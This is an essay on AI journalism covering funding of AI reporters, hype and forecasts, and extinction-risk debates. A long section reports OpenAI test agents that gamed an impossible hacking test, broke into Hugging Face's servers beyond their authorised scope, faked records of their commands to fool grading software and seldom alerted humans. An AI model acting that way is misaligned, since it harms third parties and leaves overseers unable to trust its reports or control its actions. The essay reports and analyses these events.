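The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, launched in 2022, trains journalists for three months, then pays them to work in a newsroom for nine. Its *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $135,000 and past hosts including CBS News and TIME.

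Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a public database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million in gifts to Tarbell from 2022 to 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supplied 89 percent of the money. The foundation manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another 8 percent came from Jaan Tallinn, a billionaire who regards advanced AI as an existential risk.

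In autumn 2025, OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about who had paid one of its reporters, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). The reporter, a Tarbell fellow, had written that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profit groups that criticised it. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, had given money to Tarbell, and NBC quietly added a note to the article saying so.

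Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". He was right that who paid the reporter has no bearing on whether the legal threats were real. But readers should have had the note from the start, even though the institute's recorded gift was only $150,000.

Tarbell says that it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People at Bloomberg, NBC and the Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows answer to their host newsroom's editors. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes two "firewalls", one between donors and Tarbell and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell also names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. According to *Editorial standards and ethics*, Tarbell's newsletter, Transformer,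 discloses the relationship when it reports on a funder. Coefficient Giving told Tani that it is not involved in coverage decisions.

Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But he also thought editors should be cautious about reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. His outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work. A media ethics specialist he asked for an opinion declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

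### Did the funding change the reporting?

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a review of articles by the 2025 fellows, is the most direct attempt to find an effect. It found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It also lists stories about deepfakes, cheating, eating disorders and data centres' energy use, present-day harms that reporters without a fellowship regularly cover. A handful of the fellows' stories were positive.

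The Examiner didn't compare the fellows with anyone else, so its review cannot show that Tarbell's money changed their work. A better study would compare each fellow's articles with those of colleagues covering AI in the same newsroom. Even then, a difference might only reflect whom Tarbell picked, because people who already worry about AI are probably more likely to apply.

Money could more plausibly affect the amount of coverage. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs in October 2025, and Tarbell's intake grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. A donor who pays for an AI reporter while a newsroom is shrinking gets more AI reporting without having to control what the reporter writes. Whether that distorts the news or serves the public depends on how important one thinks AI is.

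Nonprofit funding for reporting on AI is growing. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that Tarbell would give that amount to newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027. The first grant, of $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, and NPR got $250,000 for a desk that covers AI, politics and money. According to Abu-Fadel, Roose said Tarbell had never interfered with editorial decisions when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer.

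One of the most influential reporters on AI risk is therefore working on a programme that AI safety donors partly fund. The grant can't have caused the opinions he published in the New York Times in 2025, but it may help him spread them. He and Newton say they have "always resisted being doomer journalists" and call their approach "AI realism". They place sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Emily Bender at one extreme of the debate and people who want to speed AI up at the other. They don't place people who expect extinction at either extreme, which many sceptics would dispute.

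A more troubling case concerns Jasmine Sun, whom the Times hired as an Opinion writer in November 2026. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), relays allegations by the American website ZeroHedge that Sun had received a $50,000 stipend earlier that year from Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that held Anthropic shares worth more than $55 million when trading opened. According to the report, the Times ran Sun's article about what Anthropic's employees believe on the day the company set the price of those shares, and the article did not mention the stipend.

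Omidyar Network had publicly announced Sun as one of its reporters, so the stipend was not secret. On its *Reporters in Residence Program* page, Omidyar Network promises these reporters full editorial control. Tarbell said it had paid for a different article by Sun, about data centres, which disclosed the support. 凤凰网 reported no direct evidence of interference, and ZeroHedge published no reply from the Times. Still, a payment from a shareholder in the company under discussion is a closer tie than the one NBC disclosed, and a one-sentence disclosure would have been enough.

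### OpenAI's own grants

OpenAI gives newsrooms money too. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, with $25 million in cash distributed over a few years. Much of the support helps newsrooms use AI rather than report on it. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a gift that is half cash and half credits for OpenAI's products. The Lenfest Institute (2025) lists the investigative newsroom ProPublica and the owner of the Boston Globe among the participants.

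OpenAI (2026) describes these programmes as support for journalism through tools and training. Tofel, who used to run ProPublica's business side, thinks they are closer to marketing and may be meant to soften demands for regulation. He trusts editors to stay independent because he has seen them do it many times, but he thinks larger gifts bring a greater temptation "not to bite the hand". He wants newsrooms to tell readers when an AI company ultimately paid for a project, not just name the institute that passed the money on. He discloses that two of these intermediaries are occasional clients of his.

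Another funder, the Pulitzer Center, favours reporting on AI's present-day harms. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* announces up to $25,000 each for nine journalists investigating subjects such as surveillance and government use of AI. The announcement accuses big technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". The Center also has a position, so anyone who distrusts Tarbell's fellows because of their funder's views has the same reason to distrust these nine.

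Some newsrooms take money from more than one side. The Seattle Times appears among Tarbell's partners. Engadget's *OpenAI and Microsoft are funding $10 million in grants for AI-powered journalism* reports that the paper was also one of five publishers that shared in grants from the two companies. If donors shaped coverage in a simple way, it would be hard to predict which side the paper would favour.

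### Suing, selling and campaigning

When OpenAI and Microsoft announced those grants in October 2024, the New York Times, The Intercept and several other publishers were suing them for using articles without permission. After nine more regional publishers sued, CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) introduced a public tracker for such disputes and for publishers' licensing deals with AI companies. The Daily News (2026) and seven other newspaper publishers were still revising their complaint in June 2026.

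Lawsuits and licensing deals with OpenAI give publishers no clear reason to prefer stories about extinction. A publisher suing OpenAI has an interest in readers thinking badly of the company, while one that licenses its work to OpenAI has an interest in the company surviving to pay for it. The Times was suing OpenAI throughout 2025, so the lawsuit can't explain both Roose and Ezra Klein telling readers that year that AGI was near and Metz telling them it probably wasn't.

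Political campaigns spend far more than the fellowship programmes. Tofel estimates that OpenAI spent about as much on one Manhattan congressional primary in spring 2026 as it had given newsrooms through Lenfest over several years. In February, Anthropic had announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation. Campaigns can use such money to reach voters through advertisements without having to persuade an editor.

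In one case a campaign may have tried to imitate the press. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes Tyler Johnston's investigation of an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted a written interview for a site called The Wire by Acutus. Johnston could find no such reporter. He concluded that AI had generated the site, which attacked critics of the industry. He also found links between the site and a consulting firm at the centre of what he calls OpenAI's $125 million political operation, though he says only that the operation "appears" to be funding the site. If he is right, money determined what the site published, but we can learn little from this case about the BBC or the Times.

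### Should reporters disclose a source's community?

Freethink's essay asks journalists to disclose their sources' funding and ties to two overlapping movements. Rationalists try to improve reasoning and gather on the LessWrong forum, where Yudkowsky's writings have been influential. Effective altruists try to direct charity to where it does the most good, and their donors have given hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety. Whenever a story raises the fear of uncontrolled AI, the essay's writer wants the reporter to find out who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds that person's work. The writer asks the press to "situate" the warnings "within the networks that produce them", not to denounce them.

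Telling readers how sources are connected would help most when a story relies on several people agreeing. If three experts fear extinction, readers will reasonably be less impressed when they learn that all three belong to the same movement and depend on the same foundation. The same caution applies to Coxon's colleagues, who shared an employer. Emile Torres's complaint about the four guests major outlets keep inviting is largely about such connections.

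A person's ties do not refute their argument. Daniel Kokotajlo says that companies can't look inside their AI systems to check whether the systems are honest, and his friendships have no bearing on whether that is true. People also join movements because they already find the arguments convincing. Joining an anti-smoking charity doesn't make a doctor a worse judge of lung disease. Freethink's writer calls the extinction scenarios "riddled with holes" but doesn't identify any, and a reader could easily mistake the list of donors for a refutation.

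The disclosure would also have to cover more people than the essay seems to call for. The essay quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, saying that the site's ideas have heavily influenced leaders at at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, reporters would need to mention the connection both when an executive promises abundance and when a researcher predicts disaster. The essay acknowledges that the promised utopias are exaggerated too, but it focuses on the warnings.

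Roose's column on "AI 2027" shows that a reporter can give this context briefly. It mentioned Kokotajlo's ties to effective altruism, which helped readers understand his perspective, and quoted a named critic, who gave them a reason to doubt him. Disclosing such ties would add much less to an interview with Hinton, who attributes his change of mind to the progress of AI itself.

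## Were the claims about AGI inflated?

A reporter can disclose a source's employer, funders and friends and still print a false claim. Most clear cases of inflation were claims about what AI products could already do. Forecasts have a more mixed record. Some bold promises failed, some firm doubts also proved wrong, and it is too early to judge several of the most important forecasts.

Anyone judging an old article has to ask separately whether the evidence at the time justified the claim and whether the claim came true, because a claim made without good evidence was hype even if it turned out to be right.

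### The AI that can solve anything

Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Nielsen argued in *What to expect when you’re expecting robots*, a close reading of British news, that outlets had built up an inflated expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence". They used the term for "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any problem".

News coverage can give the impression that AGI exists even if no single article says so. For example, a newspaper might report on Monday that AI can find tumours, on Tuesday that AI can drive a lorry and on Wednesday that AI can choose whom to hire. These would be three unrelated programs, and none could do another's job. But because all three headlines have "AI" as their subject, someone who reads them all may conclude that one very versatile machine is making rapid progress.

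Brennen, Howard and Nielsen thought outlets created this impression through the sources and comparisons they chose. The researchers could show what articles implied, but they didn't ask readers what they had concluded. The BBC later made the same confusion explicit when its 2023 report on Geoffrey Hinton gave ChatGPT as an example of AGI.

A single model can now write software, summarise a contract and help to prove a theorem, so the expectation is much closer to the truth than it was in 2018. That doesn't make the older articles right, because they were about programs that could do only one thing.

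### Nineteen problems in one article

*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* lists mistakes that two Princeton computer scientists found repeatedly in more than 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022). Some make software seem human, such as illustrating an article about financial data with a robot. Others include exaggerating claims, relying on company spokespeople, and leaving out limitations or putting them at the end.

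Their main example is a New York Times article from December 2019, "The Machines Are Learning, and So Are the Students", about Bakpax, a product that marked homework. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the blog post that introduced the checklist, counts 19 problems in the article's 1,500 words.

| What the Times printed | Kapoor and Narayanan's objection |
|---|---|
| AI is "starting to take over repetitive tasks in classrooms, like grading" | This suggests that the software acts without supervision |
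| "The system's auto-grader teaches itself how to score" | The program only compared pupils' answers with correct answers that people had entered |
| Studies show that machine-learning systems can teach better than human tutors | The study cited never mentions machine learning |
| Bakpax "can read students' handwriting" | The phrase comes from the company's publicity |
| Online courses have "freed teachers from lecturing" | Somebody still has to record the lectures and maintain the courses |

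The claims about the auto-grader and the study are factually wrong, and the reporter could have caught both errors by asking how the marking worked and opening the study. The objection to "read students' handwriting" is weaker, because the phrase is ordinary English for what such software does, wherever the reporter found it. Bakpax's closure in May 2022 doesn't show that the software marked homework badly, since companies close for many reasons.

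A CNN report from September 2019 had better information but put it in the wrong place. In the headline, CNN said AI might be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease, but the review it was covering had found that fewer than 1 percent of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. Near the end, CNN included one expert's comment that the real story was the "shoddy" standard of evaluation.

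Kapoor and Narayanan chose their examples to illustrate mistakes, so the checklist can't show how common each one was. A few of the pitfalls they list are also open to dispute. For example, they call it a fallacy to describe AI as an inscrutable black box, because this lets developers avoid responsibility for how their products perform. But John Oliver made the black box the centre of his 2023 segment and used it to demand that companies open their programs to scrutiny.

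One of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples shows why a claim's justification and its truth need separate checks. In September 2022 they listed as unjustified a New York Times statement from February 2021 that chatbots were clumsy but "will eventually become truly conversational". They were right that the sentence offered no evidence, but the prediction came true when OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later.

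Their own checklist is also outdated in places. It warned that comparing AI with human skill hides "the fact that AI tools only work in a narrow range of settings". That was a fair description of most products in 2022, but it no longer fits the leading models.

Reporters still inflate claims about what AI can do now, often by changing a single word. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing "more than three days of research output" for each day its human researchers worked, but OpenAI had written about effort. The difference matters because agents often fail. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published that November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed without help 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a human researcher two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That is very fast improvement, but an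 agent that fails at about half its tasks over three days of work has produced less than three days of research.

### How seven forecasts stand in December 2026

The following forecasts all reached the public between 2016 and 2025, some of them through outlets already discussed.

| Forecast | Where and when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton: deep learning will outdo radiologists within five years, perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | A 2016 talk, then the New Yorker in 2017 | Wrong about training |
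| AGI is "a distant dream" | The Register, July 2023 | Disputed, and it gave no date |
| Ezra Klein's sources: AGI within two or three years | New York Times, March 2025 | Due in 2027 or 2028 |
| Kevin Roose: a company will claim to have AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 | New York Times, March 2025 | Correct |
| Daniel Kokotajlo: AI becomes a superhuman programmer in early 2027 | New York Times, April 2025 | Not due, and he has since moved his dates |
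| Demis Hassabis: AI could end all disease in about a decade | CBS, April 2025 | Due around 2035 |
| OpenAI: "very small discoveries" in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | OpenAI's website, late 2025 | Far too cautious |

These are prominent forecasts, not a random sample, so a success rate calculated from them would be misleading. The reasons some failed are more informative.

In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would soon do better. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since Hinton spoke. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

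Hinton's mistake was partly about what radiologists do. Besides interpreting scans, they decide which ones a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and carry out procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan had objected to CNN's headline on the same grounds, because the software it described performed only a small part of a diagnosis. Hinton was a leading expert on neural networks in 2016, but his advice depended on how hospitals work, so a reporter could have got a better forecast from a radiologist.

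The forecast in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* was too cautious. OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians widely regarded it as the most important unsolved problem in their field.

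The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Nobody has yet written a version that people can follow. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had unpacked the proof of an earlier, weaker result, and that one of them called its implications "staggering".

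Claims about an achievement this large can still be inflated. Romero's headline credits AI alone, although Alpöge guided the search and said Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Innovation Insights' headline, *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026), is less exciting but more accurate. The forecast "It will change everything" also has no date.

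The proof shows that OpenAI was much too cautious about discoveries. It is weaker evidence that AGI has arrived, because a computer can confirm that a mathematical answer is right, which it can't do for the work in most jobs. In mathematics, a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes.

### Doubts that also went out of date

Sceptical claims need the same scrutiny. In April 2022 the New York Times Magazine wrote that some sceptics considered language software "capable only of blind mimicry". Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably complained that the magazine had dismissed these critics as sceptics instead of engaging with their arguments. If "mimicry" means rearranging what people have already written, the Riemann proof refutes the sceptics' claim, because no one had written a proof to copy. If it means that the software does not understand what it produces, a proof cannot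 settle the question.

*Artificial General Intelligence remains a distant dream despite LLM boom* (Clark, 2023) reported cognitive scientists' doubts about bold claims from OpenAI and Microsoft. The doubts were well founded in July 2023, when investors had just valued a year-old company, Inflection AI, at $4 billion. However, researchers have no agreed test for AGI, so the claim that it is distant is as hard to check as the claim that it is coming soon. Three years later, when OpenAI's president was welcoming reporters to the AGI era, a sceptic could still reply that AGI was distant.

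The same gap makes it hard to judge between Ezra Klein and Cade Metz, who made opposite claims in the New York Times in spring 2025 about how close AGI was. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) with the critic Max Read quotes Klein as saying that "person after person" from laboratories and government had told him AGI was about to arrive. Those conversations were a good reason to report that insiders believed this, but thin evidence that they were right, especially when many of them worked for companies racing to build AGI. The scientists Metz cited thought AGI needed at least one new idea, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the newest models contain one.

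OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is a stricter standard than most. The company announced the AGI era too early by that standard. A month after its president's remark, its agents were still failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. These tasks are harder than much ordinary work, but they are also digital, well documented and close to the company's main expertise.

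Roose's forecast that a company would claim to have AGI came true. He had good grounds for it, as executives were already talking that way. But the forecast was only about what companies would say, so saying that he "predicted AGI" would give him too much credit.

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further and argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators. His article's standfirst adds that most of their predictions have been wrong. His best example is Hassabis's promise about disease, which he says leaves people who develop drugs staring into the distance. As with radiology, a specialist in AI was forecasting the progress of a different profession. New drugs must pass trials in human patients, which take years however quickly a candidate molecule can be found by computer. But OpenAI told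 the public to expect little in 2026, which it would hardly have done if insiders simply exaggerated whatever made their products sound powerful.

### Can AI "go rogue"?

Some of the inflation came from the verbs reporters used. When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, many reports said the agents had "gone rogue". Anika Collier Navaroli objected to the phrase in October in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*. She cited a warning that the Associated Press had given journalists in September: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." The agency advised reporters to explain what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect.

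Navaroli compared the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering from an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. She argues that describing software in human terms hides the people who designed it, and that journalists who borrow this language from companies help those companies avoid blame. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, adds that such language can exaggerate the threat.

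Navaroli's comparison with a child does little to support her argument. A child can want things and break rules, and she credits this one with "a ton of motivation". The hotel also presumably didn't mind what the child did, whereas Hugging Face had to lock intruders out of its servers.

The most detailed public account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including the reasoning the agents wrote to themselves as they worked.

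OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Some agents assigned work to others. On 10 July one agent found working logins for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. About 700 agents joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI says that its agents had been using such boards during training since May. That is probably what RadarOnline was referring to when it mentioned two months after Jacob Coxon's appearance with Jon Stewart, rather than the attack.

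The attack was also pointless. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. In their written reasoning, they assumed that OpenAI's grading software would check how they got those answers, and most of those that joined the attack wanted details of the software so they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without touching Hugging Face.

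Early reports gave a simpler motive. In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. METR later looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 seemed to be mainly trying to learn about the grading, and about 30 seemed to be mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. The first account was more incomplete than false, but a reporter who had written that the agents "wanted the answers" would have had to correct the story a month later.

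### Which verbs a reporter can defend

"Broke into" is a safe description of what happened to Hugging Face's servers, whatever one thinks about machine minds. "Cheated" is also safe, because the agents were instructed to use one particular weakness in their target and warned that they would fail if they used another method, and they spent days looking for ways around this restriction.

The word "knew" is a harder case. METR writes that the agents knew the attack was outside their task, and the evidence is strong. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A reporter who follows the Associated Press's advice can print "wrote" instead of "knew" and lose nothing, because readers still get the evidence and can decide what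 to call it.

The advice is clearly right about feelings. One agent greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!", but a program trained on human writing might produce that phrase whether or not it felt any excitement. A reporter can quote the greeting but shouldn't report that the agent was thrilled.

The word "deceived" is unclear unless readers know who was deceived. Some agents learned to make the record of their actions show one command while they ran another, and METR found such false entries in about 7 percent of the records. The target was almost always the grading software rather than OpenAI's staff, and the false entries were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". However, METR found only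 three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a person to what the others were doing.

"Went rogue" is the hardest to defend, because it implies that the agents had been loyal and then turned, and it omits OpenAI's role. Ball reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place". The company had switched off filters that normally stop its models from hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. METR agrees that the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards in general, because its agreement with the company excluded them.

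Mitchell also points out that OpenAI's staff could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention. That is a good answer to fears of an unstoppable machine. It is less reassuring about human control, because staff have to notice a problem before they can stop it, and large companies now run more agents than people can watch.

Coverage can also mislead readers by attributing too little agency to AI. "OpenAI's software malfunctioned" would leave out the most newsworthy facts, that no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face and that many of them had written that it was off limits. A more defensible sentence would be: "Hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing, with some safeguards switched off, broke into another company's servers although nobody had told them to." This identifies the builder, the victim and the behaviour without relying on a theory of what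 an agent is.

Ball finds METR's vocabulary of "workstreams", "recruiters" and "coordinators" misleading. He quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who notes that such accounts never present the companies as responsible for an experiment. METR's description of its analysis gives this criticism some support. Three people had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools to analyse it. They warn that these tools may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

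Ball is less accurate when he writes that OpenAI "commissioned" the report, which suggests that METR was a paid consultant. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis, and OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication.

### Extinction and the limits of the record

Nobody can yet tell from the record whether warnings of extinction are inflated. A sceptic would expect people to survive each year, but so would Evan Hubinger, who thinks there is a good chance that extinction won't happen. Journalists can only check the steps in the argument and ask whether the evidence justified the way they printed it.

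Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make the broadest case against the warnings in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term for unrelated kinds of automation, and say that language models produce plausible text without meaning anything by it. They argue that people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction both wrongly assume that these models are becoming powerful minds. Bender and Hanna say that both groups also draw attention to an imaginary future and away from the companies that are now replacing workers, copying books and selling unreliable products to hospitals and governments.

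British politics gives Bender and Hanna an example of someone who has both warned about AI and promoted it. Matt Clifford, whom the BBC quoted in its 2023 report on Hinton as calling for urgent investment in AI safety, later wrote the British government's plan for economic growth through AI. On Bender and Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, their guest Gina Neff recalled that he had earlier helped to set up an institute that put "loads of resources" into existential risk. Two governments had therefore sought his advice, on AI's dangers and on its opportunities. Someone who thinks AI is powerful can consistently believe in both, so the example shows that the two views share this assumption, but not that the assumption is false.

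Events have weakened the part of Bender and Hanna's case that depends on AI's abilities being limited. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did real damage, whether or not these systems meant or understood anything. A system could also be dangerous without understanding what it was doing. But Bender and Hanna's argument about priorities doesn't depend on AI being weak, because powerful AI can also take people's jobs and copy their books, perhaps on a larger scale.

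In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may eventually transform society as electricity did, but they expect this to take decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build products from it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's ability from its power, meaning what people allow it to control, and they think ordinary precautions such as audits, restricted access and monitoring can limit that power. They consider estimates of the chance of extinction too speculative to guide policy.

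Radiology fits their account well. Software became good at reading scans, and hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

The writer Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027", replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that people had adopted chatbots remarkably quickly, including professionals who used them without their employers' approval. Their more important objection was that an AI company can use AI to improve AI without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. If that makes progress fast enough, slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection.

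OpenAI's agents doubled their success at research tasks between March and October 2026 without any institution outside the company having to adapt, which supports the reply. But this was possible partly because OpenAI, unlike a hospital, was free to let the agents fail. Faster researchers also don't necessarily lead to a superintelligence, since experiments need time and computing power too.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In a joint article for the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that AGI in a strong sense would not be normal if companies built and released it soon. They disagree mainly about whether such systems are coming soon and how much warning people would get. Reporters can follow evidence on both questions, for example by asking every few months what share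 of its research a company has handed over to AI agents and how often those agents break their instructions.

Few interviewers asked anything so specific in September 2026. Ball describes a CNN interview in which Coxon was asked how AI could lead to extinction and told the audience to consider the OpenAI hack. Ball thinks the interviewer should have replied, "so that's it?" The hack was good evidence that large numbers of agents can work together on something their developers have forbidden, and that a leading company may not stop them in time. Both are steps in Kokotajlo's story of how people might lose control. The story also requires that the agents would harm people to reach their goals and have a way to kill everyone.

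The records are mixed on harm to people. One agent used the message board to propose emailing a researcher for access to private data. Another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first complied, although both were using a computer system that agents had broken into. A third declined to join the attack on Hugging Face. Such restraint was rare. The scope that METR had agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

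## Does extinction coverage change opinion or crowd out present-day harms?

The best experiments suggest that reading warnings of extinction from AI doesn't make people worry less about its present-day harms. There is far less evidence on whether extinction stories displace coverage of harms such as fraud and biased software, or take up time that ministers would otherwise spend on them.

### The case that warnings distract

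The complaint is older than ChatGPT. One expert interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories like those in Nick Bostrom's book made AGI easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk didn't necessarily lie there. In May 2023, two weeks after news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) urged people to "recognise when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems.

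The best-known version of the distraction argument is a Nature editorial from the following month, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the companies. The editorial adds that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Natasha Lennard was still making the distraction argument in The Intercept in September 2026. Truthdig's essay *Discipline and Punish*, published the same month, warned in its standfirst that the threat of apocalypse "is used to misdirect both opposition and regulation".

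The argument that extinction coverage crowds out present-day harms is strongest when it doesn't depend on motives. Adam Conover's claim that existential risk was invented to distract people fails if those giving the warnings are sincere. But even a sincere and correct warning can take attention from other problems, because a front page has room for only a few stories and a minister can meet only so many people in a week. An extinction story has famous speakers and enormous stakes, and no company has to compensate anybody if readers believe it. A story about mortgage software that turns down black applicants has a victim, a responsible company and a remedy that would cost that company money. If the extinction story runs instead, the company benefits whether or not anyone planned it.

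In their TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) replied that people can take the long-term danger seriously and still talk about present harms. That is clearly possible, but whether it happens depends on what editors print, what the public worries about and what politicians act on, and each of these needs its own evidence.

### Space in the news

Extinction appeared in only 7 percent of the articles about AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues studied, so it can't have crowded most other harms out of the news between 2022 and 2024. It might still have done so for a few weeks at a time.

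Attention to extinction has come in waves. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalled the alarm of a few years earlier and remarked that people had since moved on to using AI for work, school and birthday parties. This was an exaggeration, since the press wrote a lot about "AI 2027" and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2025. Researchers could still test whether extinction coverage crowds out other harms by comparing coverage of those harms in the quieter months with coverage in September 2026.

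Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The result isn't obvious, because an alarming story can also draw coverage to other harms. For example, the Associated Press's first report on Jacob Coxon's resignation also covered the summer's break-ins by AI models, a harm that had already happened.

### Five headlines and 10,800 people

The evidence about readers is much better. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists from the University of Zurich, reported three experiments with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

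One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with the article's opening lines. Another read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. This question did not clearly separate what AI could do from what it probably would do, so from the second study onwards participants also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed their ratings.

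| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
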